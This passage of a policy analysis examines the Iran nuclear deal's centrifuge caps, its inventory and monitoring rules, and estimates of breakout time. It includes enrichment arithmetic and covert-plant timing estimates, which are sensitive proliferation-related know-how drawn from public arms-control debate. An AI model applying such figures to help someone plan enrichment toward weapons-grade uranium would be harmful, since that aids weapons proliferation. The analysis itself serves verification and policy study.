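All the small cascades were in use in 2015, and all the idle ones were large. Iran had to give up 24 of its 54 working cascades, leaving 30. If it had kept only large ones, the cap would have been 5,220. The parties could also have set a round cap of 5,000, with 22 small cascades and eight large ones. The 5,060 figure may simply reflect which cascades Iran preferred to keep.

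Lewis gives 14 cascades of 164 centrifuges and 16 of 174, which would total 5,080. In its February 2016 report, the IAEA found 5,060 centrifuges in 30 cascades, which fits only the reverse split of 16 cascades of 164 and 14 of 174.

### Fordow and the total of 6,104

The 1,044 IR-1s at Fordow filled six cascades of 174, all in one wing of the plant. Iran had to clear the other wing completely.

Two of the six cascades, with 348 machines between them, were to separate stable isotopes, which are non-radioactive forms of other elements with medical and industrial uses. Iran was to do this work in partnership with Russia. These two cascades had never held uranium hexafluoride, and Iran had to disconnect them from its main supply pipe. In the other four, Iran had to remove the pipework that allowed tandem operation. Two of these four stood idle from the start, while the other two could keep spinning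 empty until the isotope cascades were ready. The idle machines could serve as spares for the isotope work.

Adding the centrifuges at Natanz and Fordow gives 6,104. The White House's *Parameters for a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, a summary of the framework that negotiators reached in Lausanne on 2 April 2015, states this total and specifies that all 6,104 would be IR-1s. Annex I lists the two numbers separately. The distinction matters because the limits last 10 years at Natanz and 15 at Fordow, and Iran may use uranium only in the Natanz machines. The total therefore overstates by about a fifth the number of centrifuges Iran could use for enrichment.

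The total also omits the research centrifuges, all the centrifuges in storage, and one old IR-1 cascade at the pilot plant, though these stayed in Iran. Iran could leave that cascade standing only after removing the rotors and injecting epoxy resin into the pipes.

Olli Heinonen, a former head of the IAEA's inspectors, objected to the Fordow arrangement before the deal was final. He argued that because the 1,044 machines would stay installed, Iran might quickly return them to enriching uranium, whatever the technical and monitoring arrangements. The text does not really remove that risk, but it makes the step easy to detect, because finding uranium where none should be is a simpler test than deciding whether a spinning cascade is being used for a permitted purpose. Under paragraph 51, the IAEA would record how much uranium residue past enrichment had left in the plant, so that anything new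 would stand out, and inspectors could visit daily.

### Surplus machines and replacements

Under paragraph 29, Iran had to move the surplus centrifuges from the main plant's working hall to storage in Hall B, the unused production hall next to it. Iran also had to remove pipework, valves, pressure sensors and the frequency inverters, which control the speed of the rotors. In autumn 2015 technicians were removing an average of six IR-2ms a day from Natanz and nine IR-1s a day from their places at Fordow, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran removes centrifuges from enrichment plants*. Iran had a year to move the surplus from Fordow to Hall B, and the IAEA's director general, Amano (2017), confirmed in *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano on Iran* that it had met the deadline.

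JINSA had called for this equipment to be permanently destroyed, or at least stored well away from the plant under IAEA control, arguing that Iran could rebuild more easily from dismantled machines. By the February 2015 counts, the surplus was about 12,200 IR-1s (10,360 from the main plant, 1,666 from Fordow and 164 from the pilot plant), twice as many as stayed installed. The text relies on continuous monitoring rather than destruction or off-site storage. For 15 years the IAEA could use seals and cameras to confirm that the machines stayed in Hall B unless needed as replacements. Some of the seals were electronic and reported their status to inspectors at the site. Reinstalling a cascade would also have meant bringing back its pipes and inverters, which were in the same monitored store.

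Centrifuges break, so Iran needed spares, but each replacement could change what the count of machines represented. Paragraph 29 allows a stored IR-1 to replace only a failed or damaged IR-1, one for one. Under paragraph 30, the IAEA confirms that the old machine has failed before anyone removes it.

That confirmation prevents Iran from reporting a working centrifuge as broken and moving it to a secret site. It also prevents Iran from replacing weak centrifuges with the best of the 12,200 spares. Such selection can matter, as the higher average at Natanz in 2010 suggests. The annex leaves the method of confirmation to "established practice".

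Paragraph 61 limits the manufacture of centrifuges and their parts to what the deal requires. Under paragraph 62, Iran had to use its stored IR-1s first, and could start building new ones only if the stock fell to 500 or below during the ten years. Even then, it could build no faster than the average monthly crash rate (a crash is the failure of a rotor at speed) and could not take the stock above 500. If 20 machines a month were crashing, for example, Iran could build up to 20 a month, enough to replace the losses but not to add to the reserve.

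In practice, Iran was unlikely to reach the threshold. If all the stored IR-1s were fit for use, it would have had to lose about 1,170 a year for ten years to get down to 500. That yearly loss is nearly a fifth of the 6,104 installed machines, and more than Stuxnet destroyed. On Implementation Day, the IAEA noted that Iran was making no IR-1s because its stock was above the threshold.

Inspectors check that the machines installed, the machines in storage and the confirmed failures add up to the previous inventory plus any new production. They count each IR-1 as one machine, regardless of how well it performs.

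### Research on other models

Paragraph 32 forbade research that accumulated enriched uranium, which Iran could otherwise have used to get around the cap. For ten years, Iran could test only the IR-4, IR-5, IR-6 and IR-8 with uranium. It could run mechanical tests, in which the machine spins without uranium, on up to two single centrifuges of each of those four models and of the IR-2m, IR-6s and IR-7. Iran could not build or test any type that the deal did not name. Engineers could work on a new design by computer, but they needed approval from the Joint Commission, the body of all the parties, before building a prototype for testing.

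Under the deal, Iran could test one IR-4 on its own and a cascade of up to ten, one IR-5, and single machines and small cascades of the IR-6 and IR-8. After eight and a half years, it could test up to 30 each of the IR-6 and IR-8. It had to dismantle the pilot plant's IR-2m and IR-4 cascades, which each had room for 164 machines.

Inspectors could check the limits on advanced centrifuges without knowing how well the machines performed. Iran could test them with uranium only at the pilot plant, where inspectors could count them. Iran also had to weld the pipes of the IR-6 and IR-8 cascades so that the enriched and depleted gas recombined and neither could be drawn off separately. To verify this, inspectors only had to check that the welds were intact.

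The deal's list of models for uranium research omits the IR-1. The pilot plant's test area had 17 IR-1s in February 2015, and under the deal Iran could no longer use uranium there to work out how to improve their performance. But paragraph 50 let Iran test, modify and balance IR-1s for the stable isotope work, and some of what engineers learned from that might have been useful at Natanz too.

### Rotor tubes and bellows

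All of these counts cover machines that inspectors know about. To guard against centrifuges built in secret, paragraphs 79 and 80 extend the count to two centrifuge parts, rotor tubes and the bellows (flexible joints) that connect the sections of a long rotor. The count of parts lasts 20 years, twice as long as the cap on centrifuges.

Iran had to give the IAEA an initial inventory of every rotor tube and bellows it possessed, including those inside existing centrifuges, and report changes afterwards. Inspectors could count and number each part. The interim agreement had been narrower. By early 2015 the IAEA had managed access to the workshops and a list of the rotor assemblies meant to replace failed machines. With the full inventory, a centrifuge at a secret site would need either a part missing from the list or one that Iran had made in secret. The inventory also helped at Natanz, because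 an inspector walking past a cascade sees the casings but not the rotors, which determine what the machines can do.

Iran also had to declare the equipment that makes these parts: flow-forming machines, which shape metal tubes; filament-winding machines, which wind carbon fibre; and the mandrels that give the tubes their shape. Continuous monitoring, with cameras and other surveillance, would show whether Iran was using the equipment only for centrifuges that the deal allowed.

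This part of the system depends most on Iran's honesty at the start, because a numbered inventory makes it hard to take parts out of the known stock but cannot show that the first list was complete. The Belfer Center warns that the IAEA might be unable to verify that Iran had declared all its centrifuges and sensitive equipment. Iran's missile programme uses the same kinds of machines and materials, and Iran did not have to declare those or open them to inspection, so it could later divert some of them to centrifuge production. Officials and experts interviewed for *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2016), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, also listed undeclared material and activities among the IAEA's main difficulties.

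Outsiders could not check Iran's inventory of rotors and bellows. In March 2016 the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute, complained that the IAEA had not published the numbers or types of these parts. FDD (2016) considered the figures essential for estimating breakout time and as a baseline for later monitoring. The complaint seems fair, because anyone could compare the 5,060 machines at Natanz with the text of the deal, but only the IAEA and the governments it briefed could judge how many more centrifuges Iran had the parts to build.

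The checks were fairly inexpensive. The IAEA estimated that it needed about $10 million a year beyond its existing safeguards budget, according to GAO, and planned to move 18 experienced inspectors to the work. Ordinary safeguards cover nuclear material, and an empty centrifuge contains none, so much of the authority to count machines and rotors came from the deal itself and would last only as long as Iran kept applying it.

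## How 5,060 machines became a one-year breakout time

Making one significant quantity from natural uranium takes about 5,000 SWU, according to Heinonen's March 2015 fact sheet for the Washington Institute, *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*. At 1.0 SWU a year each, 5,060 IR-1s would need almost exactly twelve months. The official American estimate involved more than this calculation, and some of the complications roughly cancel out.

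### The basic calculation

The 5,000 SWU follows from the value balance. A significant quantity is 27.8 kg of uranium enriched to 90 percent. With tails of 0.35 percent, each kilogram takes 248 kg of natural uranium and 181 SWU, so the full quantity takes about 6,900 kg of feed and 5,020 SWU. An operator with plenty of natural uranium can reduce the separative work by using more feed. With tails of 0.4 percent, the same product takes about 4,730 SWU but 8,000 kg of feed.

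If W is the separative work needed, N the number of machines and s the output of each in SWU a year, then

breakout time in months = 12 × W / (N × s)

For W = 5,000, this gives the following times in months for the machines allowed under the deal and for the roughly 9,000 enriching at the main plant in 2015.

| Output per IR-1 (SWU a year) | 5,060 machines | 9,000 machines |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 15.8 | 8.9 |
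| 0.9 | 13.2 | 7.4 |
| 1.0 | 11.9 | 6.7 |

The working range for the IR-1 therefore gives a breakout time of 12 to 16 months. American officials used 0.9 to 1.0 SWU per machine per year, the cautious end of the range, and Iran used 0.66, according to the Washington Institute's *How to Make Sure Iran's One-Year Nuclear Breakout Time Does Not Shrink*, by Heinonen and Simon Henderson. With Iran's figure, 5,060 machines would need 18 months, and Iran could have kept about 7,600 without going below a year.

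### The uranium Iran starts with

All of these times assume that Iran starts from natural uranium. In 2015 it also had several tonnes of low-enriched uranium, which the physicists Frank von Hippel and Alex Glaser called "stored enrichment work", as quoted by the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank. The Wisconsin Project, the research group behind Iran Watch, calculated that making enough material for a bomb with less than a significant quantity of uranium requires about 4,000 SWU from natural uranium, but only 955 from uranium enriched to 3.5 percent. Starting with the enriched uranium therefore reduces the remaining work by about three-quarters.

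| Starting material | 9,000 machines | 5,060 machines |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 6.8 months | 12 months |
| Ample uranium at 3.5 percent | 1.6 months | 2.9 months |

Reaching a one-year breakout time required both the cut to 5,060 machines and the limit on Iran's stock of enriched uranium. If Iran had cut its machines to 5,060 but kept its stock, it would have been about three months from having enough material for a bomb, hardly further away than before the deal. If it had given up the stock but kept 9,000 machines, it would have been about seven months away.

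The limit of 300 kg is well below what one bomb requires. Albright and Burkhard (2020), in *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks*, estimate that making 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium takes about 1,250 kg of 3.5 percent material, so the permitted stock would supply about a quarter of the material for a bomb and Iran would have to make the rest from natural uranium. Even so, 300 kg of hexafluoride at 3.67 percent takes roughly 860 SWU to produce, or two months' output from 5,060 machines at 1.0 SWU per year each. The 8,714 kg that Iran held in May 2015 had taken about 23,000 SWU, more than four years' output from the same machines.

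Breakout time also depends on how enriched the stock is. Albright and Burkhard estimate that 900 kg is needed at 4.5 percent, and the extra percentage point of enrichment can shorten breakout by up to 15 to 20 percent. Uranium at 20 percent has already undergone about nine-tenths of the work needed to reach weapons grade. The negotiators therefore also had to deal with Iran's remaining 20 percent material, which could have undone the effect of the centrifuge cap.

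The limit on the stock is harder to maintain than the limit on machines because the permitted centrifuges keep adding to the stock. In his written Senate testimony, *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA)*, Albright (2015) expected about 5,000 IR-1s to make 100 kg of low-enriched hexafluoride a month, a third of the allowance. To stay under the limit, Iran would have to keep exporting or diluting the material, or pause production. FPRI thought Iran could attempt a slow "creepout" by letting the stock grow and blaming technical trouble. It argued that with a low enough cap on machines, Iran would have to install more centrifuges to get the same effect, which would be much harder to pass off as an accident.

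Albright estimated that exceeding the limit by a few hundred kilograms would shorten the breakout time by a few to several months, and that a stock above about 1,200 kg could bring it below six months. At 100 kg a month, Iran would need nine months to go from 300 to 1,200 kg, and inspectors would be measuring the stock throughout. Heinonen expected a faster decline. In *Iran's Breakout Time Drops Below Administration Benchmarks*, published by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies in July 2016, he wrote that such an excess would cut the time to half a year "within just a few months".

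### What the American estimate assumed

In his March fact sheet, Heinonen calculated shorter times than the US government did and wanted to know what parameters it had used. Officials later explained some of them. Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz, a nuclear physicist, attributed the one-year figure to the deal's combined limits on stocks, centrifuges, research and Fordow (*Testimony before the Senate Foreign Affairs Committee*, 2015). The estimate also relied on the IR-1's observed output and on the cascades at Natanz staying as they were.

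Another assumption concerned the machines in storage. Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal*, whose author had worked on the American factsheet for the interim agreement, says that the time needed to install, balance and spin thousands of stored centrifuges played "a significant role" in the estimate. Albright and Burkhard report that the Energy Department assumed Iran would reinstall IR-1s during a breakout but leave its IR-2ms in storage, and that senior department officials told one of them this several times.

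Some of these assumptions shorten the simple twelve-month estimate. Subtracting the separative work already done on the 300 kg stock cuts it to just under ten months, and adding two cascades of stored IR-1s a month cuts it to about eight. The official estimate was still a year, so losses and delays in the process must add roughly four months.

A cascade built for reactor fuel has too few stages to take natural uranium to weapons grade in one pass. Albright and Burkhard describe a four-step route, developed for Pakistan's programme under Khan and passed on to Iran, that enriches natural uranium to 3.5 percent, then to 20, 60 and 90 percent. Iran would have to divide its cascades among the steps, and each would work less efficiently than the value balance assumes. Albright's institute and centrifuge experts at the University of Virginia spent several years simulating the process and found that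 calculations for ideal cascades gave breakout times that were much too short.

A recent model in Strategic Simplicity produces much the same result. It starts with 5,000 SWU a year and 300 kg of enriched uranium and adds two IR-1 cascades a month. Iran has enough 3.67 percent material for a bomb after seven months and needs nearly two more to enrich it to 90 percent, for a total of about nine months if it can rearrange its cascades instantly. Strategic Simplicity attributes most of the remaining gap to one year to the time needed to rearrange them, though it acknowledges "some hand-waving".

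### Independent estimates

Outside analysts' estimates of the breakout time ranged from about six months to more than a year. Some were based on the number of machines under discussion at the time, and others on the final terms.

| Estimate | IR-1s enriching at the start | Output of each, SWU a year | Starting uranium | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belfer Center | about 5,000 | observed average | up to 300 kg enriched | about 12 months |
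| Heinonen, March 2015 | 6,500 | 1.0 | natural | about 9 months |
| Heinonen, March 2015 | 6,500 | 1.0 | 500 kg enriched | 7–8 months |
| Washington Institute, June 2015 | 5,060 | 1.3 | up to 300 kg enriched | 7–8 months |
| Wisconsin Project, autumn 2015 | 5,060 | 0.79 | natural | 12 months |
| Albright, August 2015 | about 6,000 | not stated | 300 kg enriched | 12–14 months |
| Albright, stored IR-1s added | as above | not stated | 300 kg enriched | 9–10 months |
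| Albright, stored IR-2ms added first | as above | 4 for the IR-2m | 300 kg enriched | 6–7 months |

The Washington Institute's June estimate gives a short breakout time because it assumes each IR-1 does more separative work. It relies on an August 2014 remark by Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, that IR-1s in practice yielded "less than 2 SWUs". Heinonen and Henderson took this as a figure in hexafluoride units and converted it to 1.3. But "less than 2" is an upper bound, and the plant's recorded averages were well below 1.3. Brookings, which seems to have the better argument, also doubts that Iran had been holding its machines back, since for years Iran had wanted to build up a large stock of enriched uranium as fast as it could.

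The Wisconsin Project agrees with the official estimate partly by coincidence. It assumes a bomb core of 16 kg, as in an Iraqi design from the 1980s, and a 20 percent processing loss, so Iran would have to enrich 20 kg instead of 27.8 kg, which shortens the time. It also credits each IR-1 with only 0.79 SWU, which lengthens the time. At 1.0 SWU per machine, the Wisconsin Project's bomb would take nine and a half months, and at 0.79 SWU, a full significant quantity would take fifteen months. Some experts the Wisconsin Project cites think 7 kg could be enough for a moderately skilled designer who accepted a lower yield. Brookings replies that a country risking everything on its first bomb would probably choose a design more certain to work.

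Estimates also differ in how much they allow for inefficient cascades. Heinonen estimated that 6,500 machines with 500 kg of enriched uranium would need seven to eight months, but FPRI cites a calculation by Albright's institute that 6,000 machines with the same stock would need a full year. The 500 extra machines account for less than a month of that gap. Heinonen's figure is close to what the value balance gives for ideal cascades, whereas the institute's simulations include the losses between steps. Iran had never made weapons-grade uranium, so nobody could check either method against experience, but the simulations are probably the better guide to Iran's actual cascades.

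### Reinstalling the stored machines

The biggest disagreement was over the stored centrifuges, which Iran would presumably use if it raced for a bomb. How much they would help depends on how many cascades Iran could install in a month.

Suppose Iran starts with 5,060 IR-1s at 1.0 SWU a year each, needs 5,000 SWU and installs two cascades at the end of each month. Two IR-1 cascades of 170 machines add 340 SWU a year, while two IR-2m cascades of 168 machines, at 4 SWU each, add 1,344. If Iran installs only IR-1s, it finishes after about 9.3 months. If it installs the six IR-2m cascades first, its capacity rises from 5,060 to about 9,100 SWU a year within three months, and it finishes after about 7.2 months. This rough estimate leaves out the enriched stock and the losses between steps, but comes close to Albright's results. The thousand IR-2ms mattered more than the far larger number of stored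 IR-1s because Iran could install only a few cascades at a time.

The rate of two cascades a month was an estimate. Albright reports that another government in the talks thought Iran could manage no more than that, while Moniz told senators that reinstalling everything would take two to three years, which works out at two to just over three cascades a month. Iran's record supports estimates in this range. According to Brookings, Iran installed slightly more than 5,000 centrifuges in the year to November 2012 and another 6,000 in the following year. The faster pace is about three cascades a month, though hurrying the work tends to break machines.

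In July 2016 Salehi claimed that Iran could restore its earlier capacity within 45 days. Heinonen thought this plausible because the pipes, electronics and cooling systems were in storage with the machines and Iran had already installed more than 20,000 centrifuges. But to replace just the roughly 4,100 machines that had been enriching at the main plant in that time, Iran would have had to install about 90 a day, compared with an average of 16 a day in its fastest year.

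Albright acknowledges that Iran would have taken a risk by relying on IR-2m cascades that had never enriched uranium. He still expected Iran to install them first, because it had run a test cascade of the same model for several years and the gain in speed was so large. Albright and Burkhard's later method, which allows more fully for inefficient cascades, gives 12.4 months if Iran reinstalls only IR-1s and seven to eight if it also uses the IR-2ms. The official one-year estimate therefore holds up well on the Energy Department's assumption, but that assumption looks optimistic for a worst-case estimate. Iran may also have had more IR-2ms than the 1,008 at the main plant, and some experts speculated that it had built as many as 3,000.

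Alan Kuperman, a political scientist at the University of Texas, argued in the New York Times for destroying the surplus centrifuges. He found it "laughable" to assume that Iran would race for a bomb with only its 5,060 permitted machines. Brookings agreed that Iran would use the stored ones but opposed destroying them, because Iran would then have demanded factories to make replacements for broken IR-1s, and legitimate production would have made secret production harder to spot. This is a good reason to keep the old IR-1s but a much weaker one to keep the IR-2ms, which the permitted cascades could not use as spares.

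### Bargaining over the number

In March, shortly before the framework agreement, Jahn and Klapper (2015) described how the American position on centrifuge numbers had moved in an Associated Press report, *Draft nuclear deal limits Iran's uranium centrifuges to 6,000*. The table converts each number into a breakout time, assuming natural uranium, 1.0 SWU per machine and no reinstallation.

| Position | IR-1s or equivalent | Simple breakout time |
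|---|---|---|
| Washington's original ceiling | 500–1,500 | 3.3–10 years |
| Possible compromise, early 2014 | 4,000 | 15 months |
| Figure discussed in early 2015 | 6,500 | 9 months |
| Draft of March 2015 | 6,000 | 10 months |
| Final limit on enriching machines | 5,060 | 12 months |
| Machines Iran was running | about 10,000 | 6 months |
| Khamenei's long-term aim | 190,000 | 10 days |

The March figure of 6,000 is close to the final total of 6,104, so it probably included the machines that would stay at Fordow without enriching uranium. American officials told the Associated Press that focusing on centrifuge numbers alone missed the point, because the limits on enrichment level and centrifuge type also helped lengthen the breakout time to a year.

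Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, had spoken of eventually having the capacity of 190,000 IR-1s, roughly the scale a civilian fuel industry needs. The Wisconsin Project calculates that a year's fuel for Iran's only power reactor, at Bushehr, takes about 100,000 SWU, or a year's work by 126,500 IR-1s at 0.79 SWU each. Russia had a contract to supply that fuel for ten years, so Iran had no immediate need to make its own. The 5,060 machines Iran kept would take about 25 years to produce one year's fuel for Bushehr, but only about one year to produce material for a bomb. A plant large enough to fuel the reactor could make a significant quantity in under three weeks. Iran therefore could not build the capacity it wanted and still meet the one-year target.

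A much lower cap would have gained less time than the table suggests if the surplus machines had stayed in storage. With 1,500 IR-1s, breakout would take 40 months by the simple calculation, but only about 11 months if Iran could reinstall two cascades a month, starting with the IR-2ms. Beyond a certain point, American negotiators had more to gain from slowing reinstallation than from removing another thousand working IR-1s.

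### The national laboratories

The American negotiators had scientists who could test each proposal. *In U.S. Labs, a Race to Stop Iran* (Sanger and Broad, 2015), a front-page New York Times report, revealed that Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had a secret replica of Iran's nuclear facilities. The full text, which appeared on NDTV as *In Atomic Labs Across US, a Race To Stop Iran* (2015), describes a plant with centrifuges that Libya had surrendered more than a decade earlier and others built since. These machines let the United States test its assumptions about centrifuge performance, and scientists used them to produce what they told President Obama were the "best reasonable" estimates of how fast Iran could move.

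Kevin Veal, an official of the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, attended every negotiating session and sent questions back to the laboratories. The laboratories sometimes had only hours to answer, and they checked one another's work. Late in 2014, a computer scientist from the Livermore laboratory got a call asking his team to reassess Natanz immediately. The negotiators wanted to know whether a design with more than 6,000 spinning centrifuges would still keep Iran a year from having enough uranium for a bomb. The team concluded that it would.

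That answer shows that the official model gave a longer breakout time than simple division does. At 1.0 SWU each, 6,000 machines would need only ten months, even without any enriched stock. To reach a year, the model must have used a lower average output, about 0.83 SWU per machine, or included some allowance for losses and delays.

The laboratories also helped develop the proposals. The idea of using Fordow for research came up at a dinner between American experts and negotiators in Vienna in the summer of 2014. In March 2015 Oak Ridge spent a Friday night and Saturday checking whether centrifuges at Fordow could separate isotopes for medicine without being easy to switch back to enriching uranium, and reported that the plan was feasible. At the talks, a scientist would sometimes tip out a bowl of chocolates and rearrange them to show the Iranians a proposed layout. Moniz said of the April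 framework that the laboratories' work had helped define American negotiating positions. The laboratories' involvement gives the official estimate more weight than a calculation from public data, but outsiders could not examine the classified work behind it.

### Is breakout time a good measure?

FPRI argued before the deal that a year's breakout time meant very little. It reasoned that Iran would have to use one bomb's worth of uranium to test the design, which would leave nothing to deter an attack, and that even enough material for three bombs would leave success uncertain. A usable arsenal was therefore further away than the two months that officials kept citing, and FPRI thought the short figure made a weak deal look better than it was. It quoted Gary Samore, a former White House adviser on weapons of mass destruction, who said that a year "is what they need to have in order to sell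 the deal".

Supporters of the deal accepted much of this. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* says it is highly improbable that Iran would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for a single untested weapon. It concludes that the limits are safer than they look, because material for several bombs would take longer to make and give inspectors more chance to notice.

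The one-year breakout time was meant to give governments time to respond. If Iran broke out openly, Heinonen thought, inspectors would notice within about two weeks and the IAEA's board would need another week or two to act. If Iran tried to hide its work, laboratory analysis of environmental samples would take at least two months and a second round another month, leaving governments only three or four months to respond. FPRI replied that bombing the plants would take no more than a few weeks, and doubted that diplomacy could stop a government already racing for a bomb.

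Covert plants are a more serious problem for the measure. American intelligence agencies thought that if Iran decided to build a bomb, it would more likely use secret facilities than declared ones. Albright and Burkhard estimate that a hidden plant with 3,000 IR-2ms, supplied with enough low-enriched uranium, could make enough weapon-grade uranium for a bomb in about three months. The 300 kg limit gives some protection even here, because Iran would not have enough enriched uranium to divert. Starting from natural uranium, the same plant would need about five and a half months at 3.6 SWU per machine. The main defence against such a plant, however, is finding it through inspections and intelligence.

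In *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (Arms Control Association, 2020), Kelsey Davenport and Julia Masterson add that breakout time measures capacity, not intent. Every country has a breakout time, and a shorter one does not mean that its leaders have decided to build a bomb. Davenport and Masterson still think lengthening it is worthwhile. Breakout time also let the negotiators calculate how many more centrifuges Iran could keep if it held a smaller stock of uranium. They did not have to settle how much uranium a real Iranian bomb would need, because a different figure would lengthen or shorten the breakout time under every proposal.

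## Why the cap named one model and not a total

If every centrifuge is an IR-1, limiting the number of machines has nearly the same effect as limiting separative work. The two limits diverge quickly once Iran installs newer models. The table applies the 2016 estimates of full-cascade output to both kinds of limit. Its breakout times assume that Iran starts from natural uranium, needs 5,000 SWU and reinstalls nothing.

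| Model | SWU a year each | Capacity of 5,060 machines (SWU a year) | Breakout time with 5,060 machines | Machines allowed under a cap of 5,060 SWU a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR-1 | 1.0 | 5,060 | 12 months | 5,060 |
| IR-2m | 3.7 | 18,700 | 3.2 months | 1,370 |
| IR-6 | 6.5 | 32,900 | 1.8 months | 780 |
| IR-8 | 13 | 65,800 | 4 weeks | 390 |

A cap of 5,060 centrifuges of any model would have let Iran raise its enrichment capacity thirteenfold by switching to more powerful models. The serious alternatives were therefore to limit Iran to a set number of machines of one named model, or to limit total capacity in separative work units (SWU) and let Iran choose the machines.

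The figures in the last column are uncertain. IR-6 cascades have since averaged 5 SWU a year per machine. At that rate, the 780 machines in the table would produce only 3,900 SWU a year, and Iran could fairly have asked for about 1,010 machines.

### Machines and SWU in the 2014 talks

Under the interim agreement of November 2013, a final deal would limit Iran's enrichment "capacity", among other things, but the agreement set no unit or method for measuring it.

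Earlier proposals had counted machines. In *Centrifuges*, Albright and Stricker describe an offer Iran made to France, Germany and the United Kingdom in 2005, which began with 3,000 IR-1s and later rose to 50,000. In early 2014, they expected the new cap to be between 2,000 and 4,000 IR-1s.

That July, Iran's leaders began to discuss enrichment capacity in SWU. Khamenei said in a speech on 7 July that the six powers wanted Iran to accept 10,000 SWU, "equivalent to 10,000 centrifuges of the older type" (Reuters translation, reprinted in Ploughshares' news digest *Iran Negotiations*, 2014). The next day Salehi said that Iran defined its needs in SWU, not by the number of machines. Khamenei equated each IR-1 with one SWU a year, the same rate the deal later used.

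Western positions also switched between counting centrifuges and measuring capacity in SWU. According to *Iran and the P5+1* (2014), an August briefing by the conflict-prevention organisation Crisis Group, the six powers wanted Iran to reduce its capacity to about 1,500 SWU. The following month, Crisis Group's *As Iran talks resume, it’s time to play ‘Let’s Make a Deal’* (2014) gave the Western figure as fewer than 2,000 first-generation centrifuges. In a July post on Arms Control Wonk (2014), Mark Hibbs outlined a deal that would limit either the number of machines or the installed capacity in SWU a year, and treated the two as interchangeable.

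Both sides could therefore read each other's numbers in either unit. The choice mattered because it decided which machines Iran could install later.

### The case for naming the IR-1

The clearest official explanation came from a European diplomat, who told Crisis Group in Vienna in July 2014 that advanced machines, "even small numbers of them", made it significantly easier to break out quickly and covertly. The same month, EA WorldView, a news site, reported that the United States and its European allies refused to let Iran operate anything newer than the IR-1.

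In Senate testimony that December, *Next Steps to Achieve a Comprehensive Deal*, Albright (2014) used Iran's claim that an IR-8 could do 16 times the work of an IR-1. On that basis, 1,125 IR-8s could match the roughly 18,000 IR-1s that Iran had installed. A secret plant of that size would need a smaller factory to supply it and fewer imported parts, so inspectors and intelligence agencies would have less to find. In a more recent Iran Watch scenario, a secret site has 3,132 IR-2m, IR-4 and IR-6 centrifuges. At the outputs estimated in 2021, the site could do about 12,000 SWU a year, as much as some 12,000 IR-1s.

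A limit at Natanz can keep Iran from gaining experience with the machines that would suit a secret plant, though it cannot prevent Iran from building one. Salehi said in February 2014 that engineers tested a new model by running one machine, then two, then ten or 20, and eventually a cascade of 164, which had to run for probably two years before mass production. If the deal had capped total capacity instead, Iran could have gained that experience openly in its main production hall.

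Some negotiators seem to have counted on this lack of practice. Albright (2015), in *Evaluating Key Components of a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA)*, reports that they believed Iran would have trouble deploying the IR-6 and IR-8 even once it was allowed to. He was unconvinced, because the framework of April 2015 did not ban research on either model. Some evidence supports his view. From November 2019 Iran installed seven more centrifuge types that were not in its enrichment plan, and the Institute for Science and International Security takes this as a sign that development had continued while the deal was in force. The cap kept new models out of production but did much less to stop engineers from designing them.

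The other arguments for naming the IR-1 come mainly from analysts, and negotiators may have weighed them differently. One is that years of operation had shown roughly how much separative capacity an IR-1 had, whereas nobody had comparable data on the IR-2m, which Heinonen and Henderson put at 3 to 5 SWU a year. The 1,370 IR-2ms in the table could therefore have supplied from 4,100 to 6,850 SWU a year, and at the upper figure breakout time would fall to less than nine months. Negotiators could have rated the IR-2m at 5 SWU to be safe, but Iran would then have had to accept a limit of about 1,010 machines.

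Inspectors can also count machines without working out how much separative work each one does. Albright told the Senate that a plant's annual SWU is hard to determine and that the average can change. He saw SWU as a way to compare types of centrifuge and thought it "should not be a limit in its own right".

The saving in inspection work is smaller than it first appears. JINSA noted that even with a cap of 5,060 IR-1s, the IAEA would have to monitor the feed, product and waste of every operating cascade to confirm that Iran stayed below 3.67 percent enrichment and diverted nothing. Inspectors would therefore collect much of the data needed to estimate output, although the centrifuge count did not depend on those data.

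### The case for a cap on capacity

A capacity cap would have let Iran modernise its plants. Several groups of experts proposed versions of one in 2014, partly because they thought Iran would never settle for the IR-1.

Glaser, Mian and two Princeton colleagues (2014) proposed a two-stage plan in *Agreeing on Limits for Iran's Centrifuge Program*. For about five years, Iran would replace its IR-1s with IR-2ms while holding its operating capacity near the existing level, which they estimated at 7,000 to 10,000 SWU a year. Iran had already installed about 1,000 IR-2ms. If each did the work of five IR-1s, these would supply about half the existing capacity.

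During the same years, Iran could develop a still better model and make the parts for perhaps 10,000 machines, keeping them unassembled in a central store under IAEA supervision. The Princeton group estimated that Iran would then need at least six months to assemble and balance 1,000 machines and build the pipework, so the parts would not shorten breakout time much. In the second stage, the finished machines would go into a plant that several countries owned jointly.

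The argument rested on Iran's statement that the programme was for reactor fuel. Fuelling the Bushehr reactor would take at least 100,000 IR-1s, but the two halls at Natanz can hold only 50,000 machines. With centrifuges that each do 10 SWU, 10,000 would be enough. Pakistan had given up its version of the IR-1 in the mid-1980s, at about the time Khan's network sold the design to Iran. A country that wanted reactor fuel would have good reason to replace the IR-1.

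Albright drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the economics. He thought Iran could not compete with Russia or Urenco for several decades, if ever, so a large research programme on advanced machines would waste money whatever model it produced. That is probably right commercially, but it leaves out Iran's concern about depending on foreign suppliers, which was the reason Iran gave for wanting its own fuel.

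The Princeton plan also had two weaknesses from Washington's point of view. Its capacity of 7,000 to 10,000 SWU a year was too high for a one-year breakout time, since it would allow breakout in six to nine months even from natural uranium. A lower SWU limit could have fixed this. The second weakness was harder to fix. Glaser and colleagues acknowledged that more efficient centrifuges would make a clandestine plant easier to equip.

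Crisis Group and the Arms Control Association worked out a joint proposal in August 2014 that came closer to the American target. This is the version in Crisis Group's briefing:

| Phase | Cap on enrichment | Production machines | Limit on research machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: two to three years from 2015 | 4,500–5,400 SWU a year | IR-1 | 5 SWU a year each |
| II: until 2021 | rising to 9,400 SWU a year | IR-2ms gradually replace IR-1s | 10 SWU a year each |
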